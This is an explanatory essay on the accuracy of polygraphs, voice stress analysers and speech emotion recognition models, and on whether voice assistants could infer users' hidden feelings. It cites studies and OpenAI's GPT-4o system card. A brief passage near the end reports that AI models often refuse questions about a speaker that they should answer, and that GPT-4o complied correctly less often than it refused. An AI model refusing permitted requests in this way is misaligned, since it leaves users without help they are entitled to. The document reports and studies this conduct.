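The committee needed a measure that did not depend on how strict an examiner was. An examiner who treats even slightly suspicious scores as deceptive will catch more liars but also fail more truthful people. The accuracy index is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people wrongly failed, for every possible cut-off score. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person.

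The median index was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 in seven sets from real investigations. The index is not the percentage of correct verdicts. The National Research Council calculated that a test with an index of 0.9 classifies about 82% of people correctly when the examiner sets the cut-off so that the test is equally accurate for liars and truthful people. The same calculation gives about 78% for an index of 0.86. When examiners wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, they caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars, depending on the study.

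The committee thought that even these figures were probably too high. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that the main US science funders normally require. Laboratory volunteers, many of them students, lied about staged crimes and had little to lose. The committee noted that medical tests seldom do as well in everyday use as in early trials, where the patients are clear-cut cases and experts run the equipment. In studies of real investigations, researchers had trouble establishing who had lied. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could separate liars from truthful people "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided that the examinees had no training in beating the test.

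The National Research Council objected mainly to the theory behind the polygraph test. To conclude from a chart that someone is lying, an examiner has to assume that lying produces a particular mental state, that this state produces particular bodily responses, and that nothing else in the situation would produce them. The last assumption is false, because fear of being disbelieved and anxiety about the test affect the same measurements. The Council cited evidence that truthful people may respond like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. It expected better instruments to bring only modest improvements, because the responses are ambiguous however precisely a machine records them.

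A more sensitive microphone may measure the tension in someone's voice more exactly, but it cannot distinguish a liar's tension from that of a truthful person who feels accused.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee illustrated the problem with screening by imagining 10,000 government employees, including ten spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than it expected from a real one, and worked out the results at two cut-offs.

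| | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to protect innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first cut-off, 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, a positive predictive value of 0.5%. About 200 innocent employees fail for every spy who does. At the second cut-off, 2 of the 41 people who fail are spies, which raises the value to 4.9%, but the other eight spies pass. Changing the cut-off to fail fewer innocent employees lets more spies pass, and changing it to catch more spies fails more innocent employees.

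The second version classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but that figure could mislead, because a machine that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly without catching any spies.

The same test could be much more useful in a criminal investigation, where a police officer tests two or three serious suspects, than in screening a whole laboratory. If half the people tested were lying, about 83% of those it flagged at the first cut-off would be lying. A voice assistant that listened for concealment in every conversation would be more like the laboratory screening, because most users are not hiding anything from it at any given moment.

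Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. The committee recommended that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

### The claim of 90% accuracy

Supporters of the polygraph often put its accuracy at about 90%. In 2011, the American Polygraph Association estimated that tests used to investigate a known incident were 89% accurate on average, with a plausible range of 83% to 95%. *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* (2016), an article in the specialist journal *Polygraph*, cites this estimate.

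In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the National Research Council's report. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the report's conclusions still stood. They wrote that the comparison question test did better than chance, but that nobody knew its true error rate.

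Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) answered with a much larger collection of evidence in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, which covered 138 sets of results containing 11,053 decisions. Their overall result corresponds to an accuracy index of 0.91. They estimated sensitivity at 88% and specificity at 84%, but warned that these averages were suspect because the studies had used different scoring rules. They found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Handler worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection tests.

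The two sides disagree mainly about whether the published figures apply to real investigations. The figures themselves are similar, since 0.91 is close to the 0.86 and 0.89 in the earlier review. Honts and colleagues found that test results matched the truth more closely in field studies (a correlation of 0.76) than in experiments (0.64), and that accuracy was higher when the person tested had more at stake. They take this as evidence that laboratory studies do not exaggerate the polygraph's accuracy.

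The higher field figure may have another cause. Researchers often learn who was guilty from a confession, and police usually press for a confession after a suspect fails the test. Suppose the machine gives random results and the police test suspects one by one until somebody fails. If that person is guilty and confesses, the researchers record a correct "deceptive" result and count everyone who passed earlier as a correct "truthful" result. If the person who fails is innocent, no confession follows and the case never enters the study. Every recorded result would then be correct, even though the test was worthless. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar used a similar thought experiment, but Honts and colleagues dismissed it because it is not evidence that real studies went wrong this way. Their objection is fair, but combining many studies does not correct a bias the studies share.

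The dispute matters a great deal to someone charged with a crime, but it hardly affects the case against screening. With a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 84%, about 1,580 of the 10,000 employees would fail and nine of them would be spies, so the positive predictive value would still be about 0.6%.

### Voice stress analysis in an Oklahoma jail

Voice stress analysis software is said to detect deception from stress-related changes in the voice. The makers of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, a widely used product, say it picks up tiny tremors in the muscles that produce speech. Such software is quicker and cheaper than a polygraph. It needs no sensors on the body and can work from a telephone call or a recording, so it is closer to what a voice assistant could do.

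The National Research Council found "little or no scientific basis" for replacing the polygraph with voice stress analyzers. Analysts often disagreed about the same chart, and results from a face-to-face interview corresponded poorly with results from a telephone recording of the same interview. In a study by the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer's scores did not track other biological measures of stress. If that result is right, the product failed to measure stress, and so could not have linked stress to lying.

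Manufacturers objected that laboratory volunteers have no reason to be stressed, because nothing happens to them if they fail. To address this objection, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues interviewed 319 men who had recently arrived at the Oklahoma County jail for *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007). They asked each man about recent use of marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP, then collected a urine sample. They used the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer for about half of the study and a rival, Layered Voice Analysis, for the rest.

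The programs flagged 15% of the deceptive answers and 8.5% of the truthful ones. These are averages across the five drugs, and the rates for opiates and PCP are based on very few deceptive answers. Layered Voice Analysis did better than the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, flagging 21% of deceptive answers and 5% of truthful ones, compared with 8% and 10%. Damphousse and colleagues concluded that neither program detected deception better than chance.

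On average, the programs classified about 85% of answers correctly, but only because most answers were truthful. Across all 734 answers analysed with Layered Voice Analysis, the program was right 87% of the time, while calling every answer truthful would have been right 91% of the time.

The better results for Layered Voice Analysis also depended on who interpreted the output. The interviewers, who had about a week of training, flagged 15% of deceptive answers and 5% of truthful ones in the pooled data. When certified examiners interpreted data from the same interviews, they flagged 4% of deceptive answers and 7% of truthful ones. The interviewers had sat with the men and may have noticed something that the software did not measure. Across both products, the correlation between interviewers' and experts' judgments ranged from 0.11 to 0.52 depending on the drug, far below the 0.80 that the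 researchers considered adequate.

The company behind Layered Voice Analysis complained afterwards that the interviewers had asked questions too quickly and that answering in full sentences had made the men sound unnatural. These complaints are weak because the company's trainers had insisted on full sentences, and one had approved the procedure in writing ("It should work!"). The company's better objection was that the men faced no consequences for lying, since the interviews were confidential. But Damphousse and colleagues describe an earlier test of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer that used recordings from real criminal investigations. Examiners could not distinguish the 50 recordings of suspects whom investigators had confirmed as deceptive from the 50 of suspects confirmed as truthful.

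The company's own demonstrations were less demanding. In training sessions for Layered Voice Analysis, instructors played President Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky while the program marked parts of it as deceptive. The audience already knew the denial was false. To judge the program, they would also have needed to see how it handled true denials from equally embarrassed people.

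### How a lie detector can work without detecting lies

The software did appear to change what the arrested men said. Of the 215 who tested positive for at least one drug, 30 (14%) had denied all drug use. In a 2003 survey at the same jail that did not use the software, 49 of the 122 who tested positive (40%) had denied it.

People answer more honestly if they think the questioner can tell when they are lying, which psychologists call the "bogus pipeline" effect. Someone deciding whether to lie can only go by how likely they think they are to get caught, so the machine's real accuracy doesn't affect the decision. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that a working polygraph produces more confessions than a broken machine that the suspect believes is a polygraph. This is also why some polygraph examiners begin with the card trick.

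The effect in Oklahoma may be smaller than the gap between 14% and 40% suggests. The two surveys were more than two years apart, and the earlier one was longer and took place in a hallway. The share of users who lied fell from 33% to 11% for marijuana but only from 52% to 46% for cocaine. The men's beliefs about the program are also unclear. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), a short account of the study by the agency that paid for it, reports that interviewers told the men the program would detect deceptive answers. According to the full report, the interviewers described it only as a test of stress, although many of the men called it a lie detector.

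This effect helps explain why police officers can sincerely believe in a device that fails controlled tests. An officer tells a suspect that the computer has detected a lie, the suspect confesses, and the officer credits the computer. A fake lie detector can be useful in this way even if it cannot detect lies. Ben-Shakhar (2024), in *Some lie-detection may actually be of forensic use*, distinguishes a test's practical usefulness from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to.

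The same trust can mislead innocent people. Damphousse and colleagues mention several prominent cases in which suspects may have confessed to crimes they did not commit because they believed the software. Such suspects usually decide they must have forgotten the crime. Officials can also trust a device too much. The National Research Council worried that security staff would relax other precautions once an employee had passed a polygraph. The benefit may fade too, since people have less reason to fear a lie detector once they learn how often it is wrong.

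A voice assistant could influence its users in a similar way. If it told someone "you're hiding something" with enough authority, they might admit to a hidden feeling or start to wonder whether they had one. A developer who counted these admissions as correct detections would make the same mistake as the officer who credits the computer.

### Pitch, pauses and human listeners

Even if the voice does contain signs of lying, a product can fail because its makers chose the wrong ones. Psychologists have searched more broadly, and *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012) summarises the two main reviews of their research. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and her colleagues examined 158 possible cues to deception across 116 studies and found that liars were, among other things, less forthcoming and more tense. Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt combined 41 studies of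 nine features of speech, including pauses within answers, speech errors and speaking rate. They found that only two were reliably related to lying. Liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch and took slightly longer to begin their answers.

Both differences were small compared with the standard deviation, which measures how much people normally vary. Pitch was 0.27 standard deviations higher in lies, and the delay before answering was 0.18 longer. If both cues follow bell curves with the same spread for liars and truthful people, a detector using pitch alone would be right about 55% of the time in a group that was half liars. Adding the delay would raise this to about 56%, even if the two cues were independent.

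Spence and colleagues tested three cues on 19 native speakers of Italian, who gave true and false opinions on social issues. The speakers took longer to answer and spoke more slowly when they lied, but their average pitch did not change. An earlier study of 31 male Italian students had found higher pitch in lies. Both studies had too few speakers to settle the matter. Speaking rate is an especially unreliable cue because liars tend to speak more slowly than truthful people when they have no time to prepare and faster when they do.

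Even these small effects may be exaggerated. In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke examined the research on cues to deception and used computer simulations to model how such research accumulates. Many studies were small, many cues had been measured only a few times, and journals tend to prefer positive results. He argued that under those conditions chance alone can make some useless cues look impressive, and that the published evidence is too weak to distinguish them from real ones.

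*Neuropsychology of Emotion Processing and the Detection of Attempted Deception* (Aycock and Wurm, 2003) cites Paul Ekman's finding that pitch rises in about 70% of people when they are upset. Ekman stressed that higher pitch is a sign of emotion, which may or may not accompany deceit. If lying does raise pitch, the low, flat voice of a quiet "I'm fine" is slight evidence against a lie. A liar's nervousness could also raise the pitch while the sadness they are hiding lowers it, so that the two effects partly cancel out.

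The National Research Council reported that cues to lying tended to be stronger when people badly wanted to succeed and when they were lying about something they had done wrong. A false "I'm fine" usually fits neither case and is closer to the everyday white lies that people tell without much effort or fear.

One study did look at lies about current feelings. Ekman and his colleagues gave people a strong career incentive to conceal what they felt, then combined precise measurements of their facial movements, vocal pitch and one body movement. According to the National Research Council, this combination had a hit rate of 58% overall, or 86% among those it could classify. It therefore left about a third of people unclassified, even with facial and body evidence that a voice assistant lacks.

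Human listeners do little better than chance at detecting lies. Charles Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in 2006 and found that people judged correctly whether someone was lying 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. Honts and colleagues report that police officers are about as accurate as ordinary people, though officers tend to suspect lies and ordinary people tend to believe what they hear. However, one group of US Secret Service agents averaged 64% when judging videotapes, and some studies of police officers judging real, high-stakes lies have also found better results.

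One explanation for the poor scores is that people look for the wrong signs. Many believe, for instance, that liars avoid eye contact, which studies have not confirmed. Maria Hartwig and Bond argue instead that the cues themselves are too weak. If they are right, training listeners to use better cues will help only a little, and a computer that analyses the same cues perfectly will soon reach the same limit.

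### Could AI find what people miss?

Machine learning might overcome that limit by finding cues that psychologists have not thought to measure. Brennen and Magnussen's review *Lie Detection* finds "some promise" in automated methods, but states that all existing methods fall well short of the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

AI has advantages over the software in the Oklahoma study. It can combine hundreds of features of speech and, if it has earlier recordings of the speaker, compare that person with themselves instead of with an average person. Many weak cues can add up to a strong one. If we again assume bell-shaped variation, about 33 cues as strong as pitch would match the polygraph's laboratory index of 0.86, but only if each cue provides new information. Pitch, loudness and vocal tension all tend to rise with arousal, so a model that measures all three may mostly be measuring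 the same nervousness three times.

A lie-detection model learns from recordings that people have labelled as lies or truths. If the lies come from volunteers who were told to lie, the model learns how people sound when they lie on instruction. If they come from criminal cases, the labels may depend on confessions that an earlier lie test helped to produce. The model can also learn accidental differences between the recordings, such as a different room or a more hostile interviewer for the suspects who turned out to be guilty. It would then score well on other recordings from the same collection but fail elsewhere.

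To show that a model detects lies and not stress, researchers would have to test it on truthful people who were as frightened or embarrassed as the liars. They would also have to test it on speakers, languages and situations absent from its training data. For example, Spence and colleagues note that Russian speakers leave longer pauses than English speakers in informal monologues, so a model trained on English might wrongly classify truthful Russian speakers as lying.

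Even if a model passed such a test, most of its flags could still be wrong, as in the example of the ten spies, because so few users are hiding anything. Suppose 2% of users are hiding sadness, as in the earlier example, and the model catches 80% of them. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of the other users. None of the voice-based methods described here has come close to achieving both rates together.

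A person's words may be a better guide to lying than their voice. The National Research Council described a computer program that analysed people's choice of words, such as their use of pronouns, and correctly classified 68% of liars and 66% of truthful people in low-stakes experiments. Brennen and Magnussen also found that people detect lies better by systematically analysing what someone says than by watching for nonverbal cues. They point to growing evidence for an interview technique in which investigators let a suspect give a full account, then gradually introduce what they already know so that a guilty person's story contradicts the evidence. An assistant could use a similar method to check a user's claim about a delivery date, but not a claim about a feeling.

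## How accurately do machines read emotion from speech?

Speech emotion recognition software mostly predicts how a speaker sounds to other people. It can do this well when actors read set sentences, but everyday speech is much harder. Even the winner of a large 2025 competition, choosing from eight emotions, matched the listeners' label less than half the time. Audio language models, which take in sound and answer in text, are closer to the software in a voice assistant. Many judge emotion by the words when the words and the tone disagree.

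### How a system learns to name an emotion

A developer first needs recordings of speech. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings together 35 collections in 15 languages. Twenty-eight of the collections contain acted speech, often with actors reading the same sentence in several emotional tones. The largest, MSP-Podcast, contains more than 200,000 short clips of natural speech from 3,711 podcast speakers.

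The developer also needs an emotion label for each clip. In most acted collections, the label is the emotion the actor was trying to portray. In natural collections, listeners choose the label. At least five people judge each MSP-Podcast clip, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), and researchers usually keep the emotion with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues list no collection whose labels come from speakers' own accounts of how they felt.

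Each clip then goes through an audio encoder, a neural network that converts sound into numbers representing its patterns. Developers often reuse an encoder already trained on a lot of speech, such as the one in OpenAI's transcription system Whisper. A classifier turns the numbers into a probability for each emotion, and training adjusts the classifier to bring its answers closer to the labels. Audio language models replace the classifier with a language model. They also need a "projector", which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*).

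Suppose five people listen to the flat "I'm fine" from the earlier example. Three hear sadness, one hears no emotion and one hears anger. The majority label is "sad", so the model learns to answer "sad" for similar voices. The user was actually bored, but the listeners never asked. Now suppose there are 100 such clips, all labeled "sad" by majority vote, but only 40 of the speakers were sad. A model that always answers "sad" matches every label but is right about only 40% of the speakers. A larger network or more clips of the same kind would not fix this, because the training data doesn't show which 40 speakers were sad.

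Listeners also disagree a great deal about emotion in everyday speech. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports agreement of 0.23 on MSP-Podcast's emotion labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For 19.4% of the clips, the listeners did not agree on any label. Agreement was slightly lower for arousal (0.27) than for valence (0.33), although arousal is usually easier to hear.

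The label may therefore depend on who listened. Suppose half of all possible listeners would call a clip sad, 30% neutral and 20% angry. A panel of five would give "sad" a clear win only 50% of the time. "Neutral" or "angry" would win 22% of the time, and the remaining panels would tie, giving no label. Even a model that always gave the most common answer among all possible listeners would disagree with about three in ten of the resulting labels.

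Some developers train models on the full split of listeners' votes, so that the "I'm fine" clip counts as 60% sad, 20% neutral and 20% angry. In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) used this method to include about 20,000 clips that had no agreed label. When they replaced the votes with single labels, their main accuracy measure fell by 8% on average. A model trained on votes can predict that listeners would disagree about a voice, which is less misleading than "you sound sad", but it still learns nothing about what the speaker felt.

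### Scores on acted and natural speech

The 2025 competition, held at the speech technology conference Interspeech, attracted 93 teams (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). In the main task, their systems had to assign one of eight emotions to each podcast clip, using clips from speakers who were not in the training data.

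Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won this task by combining 14 models, 12 of which used a transcript as well as the sound. Their system correctly labeled 43% of the clips, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Its macro-F1, the usual measure in this field, was also 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity for each emotion with the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, then averages the results across emotions so that a rare one such as fear counts as much as a common one. The best teams were close together, since a single model by Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) beat more than 95% of the submissions with a macro-F1 just above 0.4.

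The test was easier than real use in one respect. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) notes that it left out clips on which listeners could not agree. An assistant has to respond to whatever a user says. The podcast clips are also more emotional than ordinary talk. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) reports that the collection's builders used machine learning to search for emotional speech.

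Positive predictive value, the share of a system's detections that are correct, falls when an emotion is rare. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of clips for eight emotions, and a system finds 43% of the sad-sounding clips, while 43% of the clips it calls sad really have that label. If only 5% of the remarks made to an assistant sounded sad, the same error rates would mean that about 22% of its "sad" answers were correct. A correct answer would mean only that listeners agreed the remark sounded sad.

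More recent results on podcasts are similar. In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) compared a range of systems on 3,113 clips from MSP-Podcast. Their own model, ASOM, had a macro-F1 of 0.38 from sound alone, and an earlier version that also received a transcript reached 0.40. The main component of the 2025 winner also scored 0.40 after they retrained it on MSP-Podcast. The competition used clips from a different part of the collection, so small differences between its scores and these mean little. The comparison left out the largest commercial models, which might do better.

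Systems recognize emotion much better in acted speech than in natural speech. Zhang and colleagues trained audio language models further on each collection of recordings and found an average macro-F1 of 0.66 for acted speech and 0.40 for natural speech. The "natural" group includes some acting, because one of its seven collections consists of lines from the sitcom *Friends*.

Some acted collections are easy because the script reveals the emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on sentences written to express one of six emotions. The model was right up to 91% of the time with the audio and a transcript, and 81% of the time with the same instructions and only the transcript. On the *Friends* lines, where the emotion depends more on delivery and earlier events in the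 scene, its accuracy with audio and a transcript was 54 to 58%, depending on the instructions. A company that advertises 90% accuracy should therefore state what the speakers said and whether they were reading from a script.

### Testing on unfamiliar recordings

A model can learn features of a particular collection of clips, such as its microphone, its actors or the habits of its listeners. Researchers usually try to prevent part of this by testing on speakers who are not in the training data. But one collection in VoxEmo has two speakers and two others have only one, so Zhang and colleagues had to split those clips at random. A model could then do well on the test by learning how one person performs anger.

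Bellver-Soler and colleagues' results show that a classifier can score much higher on speech collections it was trained on. An existing classifier, emotion2vec+, had an average macro-F1 of 0.67 across 21 collections in 13 languages, but its training data included 17 of them. On the other four, it did about as well as ASOM, which was trained on none of the 21 and averaged 0.43. On the podcasts, emotion2vec+ scored only 0.24.

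ASOM averaged 0.44 on the unfamiliar recordings, where chance would give 0.17, so some of what a model learns does carry over. More varied training data helped. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained ASOM on podcasts alone, without two acted collections in English and Italian, its average fell to 0.36.

It is harder to tell which collections are unfamiliar to an audio language model. Zhang and colleagues note that one of the models they tested, Audio Flamingo 3, had already been trained on two of their collections, and that the makers of another, Qwen2-Audio, have not disclosed its training data. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst of five prompts differed by more than 20 percentage points on 11 of the 35 collections, and by 49 points on one. An operator who slightly reworded a prompt could get very different emotion labels for the same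 users.

### When the words and the tone disagree

On most recordings, a model can do well using the transcript alone. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports that, on podcast speech, a text-only model had a macro-F1 of 0.337 and a speech-only model had 0.344.

 

That is hard to reconcile with Yadavalli and colleagues' estimate that audio carries more than ten times as much information about emotion as a sentence of text. Model size may explain part of the difference. In *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, the text model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the speech model had 317 million.

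To test whether a model hears emotion in a voice, researchers have to separate the tone from the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors had spoken with different emotions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 35%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs, it scored only 16%, although people find such sounds easier to interpret than speech. Google has since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the current state of the art.

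Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, tested four open models on speech whose words and tone often conflicted. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and used speech synthesisers to produce each one in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. They told the models to judge the tone and ignore the meaning. When a sentence named an emotion, the models gave that emotion 80 to 100% of the time, regardless of the tone. Their accuracy on the tone was 25 to 29%. A model that used only the words would score 25%, because one in four versions of each sentence had a matching tone.

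People identified the intended tone less often in the synthetic voices (39 to 62% of the time, depending on the synthesiser) than in real recordings (71%). But a conventional emotion classifier was right about half the time on the synthetic clips, so the sound contained information that the language models did not use.

Words and tone usually conflict less sharply in real speech. Jing and Laban gave each clip a mismatch score by comparing its words with its sound on valence, arousal and how dominant the speaker seemed. When gpt-audio-1.5 had the audio, an increase of one standard deviation in mismatch raised its odds of an error by 15 to 25%. The effect was not statistically clear for the two other models they tested on conversational and spontaneous speech, and it partly depended on the software used to score the sound.

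On the *Friends* lines, audio corrected a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the clips where words and tone conflicted. But it must have introduced other errors, because overall accuracy fell from 60% to 58% with one set of instructions and from 61% to 54% with another.

#### Sarcasm as a test of hidden meaning

In sarcasm, as in the flat "I'm fine", the voice may contradict the words. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well two Qwen models detected sarcasm in English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. The newer model caught more of the sarcasm when given audio as well as the transcript, but it also produced more false alarms. In English, the extra false alarms were about 10% of all clips.

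The sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have high pitch and irregular pauses, even though the sarcastic lines in the English collection were on average lower in pitch than the sincere ones. The researchers then altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. The models labeled up to 60% of the altered clips sarcastic, and the same changes also misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A Qwen model's written reasoning about one sincere line referred to a "clear contradiction between words and tone".

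An assistant would be reasoning in the same way if it heard a cheerful sentence in a flat voice and concluded that the user was sad and hiding it. These experiments show that current models can infer a contradiction that the speaker did not intend.

#### Can training fix the reliance on words?

The reliance on words seems to be a weakness of particular models, not a limit of the audio. On 17 collections where the words gave no clue to the emotion, ASOM had a macro-F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for the best audio language model without extra training on emotion. ASOM's encoder came from Whisper, which OpenAI built for transcription, so even an encoder designed to recover words keeps much information about tone. The newest commercial models also seem to perceive more than the 2025 tests suggest. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could identify most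 vocal cues when asked directly.

Developers are now training models to pay more attention to delivery. *AURAL* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni to reason briefly about a voice before answering. In the best version, accuracy rose from 66 to 72% on a collection of acted dialogues and from 53 to 60% on the *Friends* lines. For the part of the training material that came from real recordings, the researchers kept only 75,000 of 1.69 million candidate clips, looking for speech in which the delivery would change the best reply. Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions of what each voice conveyed. The trained model therefore learned that model's impressions of the speakers, which are even further from the speakers' own accounts than listeners' votes are.

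### Which speakers a system gets wrong

A system can do much worse for some people without its average score falling much. If it were right 45% of the time for most users but only 15% of the time for the 5% who have a speech disorder, its overall accuracy would still be 43.5%. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues and Bellver-Soler and colleagues report averages across speakers, so their results cannot show whether emotion errors differ by accent, gender, age or disability.

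At least 14 of the 28 acted collections in the VoxEmo benchmark have ten speakers or fewer, which is too few to separate the effects of accent or age from individual speakers' habits. The natural recordings are all in English, Mandarin or Urdu, and the Urdu collection has only 400 clips. For other languages, such as Spanish, Bangla and Polish, VoxEmo contains only acted speech, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would do with ordinary users.

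Accuracy may vary by language. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe each clip before judging it, its results improved on every collection of natural speech except the Urdu one. They think this is probably because such models have had little training in less common languages.

Listeners' labels can also hide a model's errors. People with Parkinson's disease often sound less happy to others than they are. If most listeners label such a speaker "sad", a model that answers "sad" is scored as correct, even if the speaker reports not feeling sad. The same could happen with autistic people whose intonation differs from what most listeners expect. To measure these errors, a developer would have to recruit enough speakers from each group and ask them how they felt.

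The sarcasm experiments suggest that models might also misread people who have naturally high voices or who stammer, because their speech may have the same pitch or pauses that misled the models. This is only a prediction, since the researchers altered recordings and did not compare groups of speakers, but it would be fairly easy to test.

### What better models could and could not fix

Better training could probably make models rely less on words, react less to changes in the prompt and handle unfamiliar recordings better. It could also make their confidence more meaningful. Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared the probabilities given by six audio language models with listeners' votes. All six did worse than a fixed answer based on how common each emotion was in the collection. ASOM, which was trained on listeners' votes, did much better than the fixed answer. An assistant could use probabilities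 like ASOM's to decide when to say nothing.

Sometimes a recording lacks the information needed to interpret the speaker correctly. *ProSarc* (2026) describes a sarcasm detector that uses only audio. People reviewed the 50 clips the detector was least certain about and found that 24% required visual cues, such as a facial expression. A better audio model could flag these clips as uncertain, but it could not recover the missing visual cues.

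Accuracy is also limited by the labels, because a model trained on listeners' judgments can at best predict those judgments perfectly. Such a model could support the statement "most people would say you sound sad". To justify "you are sad", the developer would need a separate study of how often people who sound that way are sad. How people sound to others and how they feel can differ greatly, as El-Tawil and colleagues found when they tested their model against speakers' own ratings.

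### A model that knows the user

Defenders of emotion inference can reply that these tests are an unfair measure of future assistants, because the model must judge a stranger from a few seconds of speech. An assistant that someone uses every day could compare the user's voice with how it usually sounds. This would remove many of the errors caused by a person's accent, age, microphone or long-term illness, which stay much the same from day to day. The assistant would also have the conversation as context. Jing and Laban point out that the emotion in a line from *Friends* often depends on what was said earlier, which a single clip leaves out.

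Such an assistant could also learn from the user's own reports. Suppose a user rates their mood every day for 90 days. They report a low mood on 14 of the 20 days when their voice is unusually flat, and on 10 of the other 70. For this user, a flat voice raises the probability of a low mood from 27% to 70%. The assistant would then have evidence for inferring a low mood that doesn't depend on how strangers interpret the voice.

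Researchers have begun to collect suitable data. *Implicit Design Choices* describes one dataset, MuSE, for which people watched emotional videos and answered personal questions in sessions of about 45 minutes.

The researchers first recorded each person speaking without an emotional prompt, as a baseline, and later collected both the speakers' own ratings and other people's. But none of the accuracy figures above comes from a model that had a user's earlier recordings or self-reports, so they do not show how much either would help. A fair test would train a model on a user's first few months of data and have it predict their mood ratings in later months. It would have to be more accurate than both always guessing the user's usual mood and predicting from the transcript alone.

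Even a model that passed this test might fail on hidden emotions. A user who wants to hide their sadness from the assistant will probably skip the mood rating or enter a false one. False ratings would train the model to associate a flat voice with feeling fine. If the user skips those days, the model learns only from days when they were willing to share their mood, and using it on other days assumes that their voice sounds the same when they are hiding something.

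## What do voice assistants do now?

OpenAI prohibits its customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, yet it promotes voice models that respond sympathetically to a frustrated user. Other companies also sell products that respond to users' emotions. Independent tests have found that models often refuse questions about a speaker that they should answer. Tests have also found that models can ignore a tone of voice they can recognise, and that a change of tone can alter their answers even when the words stay the same.

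### How OpenAI restricted GPT-4o

The system card for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, divides inferences about a speaker into two groups. An "ungrounded inference" is one that nobody could make from the audio alone, such as a guess about the speaker's intelligence, race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality or criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that ask for these. A "sensitive trait attribution" is one that the audio could plausibly support, such as a guess about the speaker's accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to hedge when it answers questions of this kind.

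Neither group's examples include emotion. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed the model before and during its release. Their topics included "emotional perception", but OpenAI reported no separate score for it.

The definitions leave it unclear which category emotion belongs in. "You are sad" looks like an ungrounded inference, while "you sound sad" is closer to the hedged answer that OpenAI wanted for questions about accents. A developer could use the two categories to justify either refusing to comment on a user's mood or commenting with a hedge.

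Training raised the share of these questions that GPT-4o handled correctly from 60% to 84%. A correct response was either a refusal of an ungrounded question or a suitably hedged answer about a trait. OpenAI combined the two in one figure, so we can't tell whether the remaining mistakes were mostly improper answers or needless refusals. OpenAI did report separate rates for requests to identify a speaker, and they differed considerably. GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of the time but correctly complied only 83% of the time.

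OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests might miss the effects of tone. It used a speech synthesiser to turn written test questions into audio, and warned that the model might behave differently when real users spoke with other intonations. It usually scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies, so most of these tests would not have detected whether the model spoke more gently to someone who sounded sad.

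### What OpenAI forbids today

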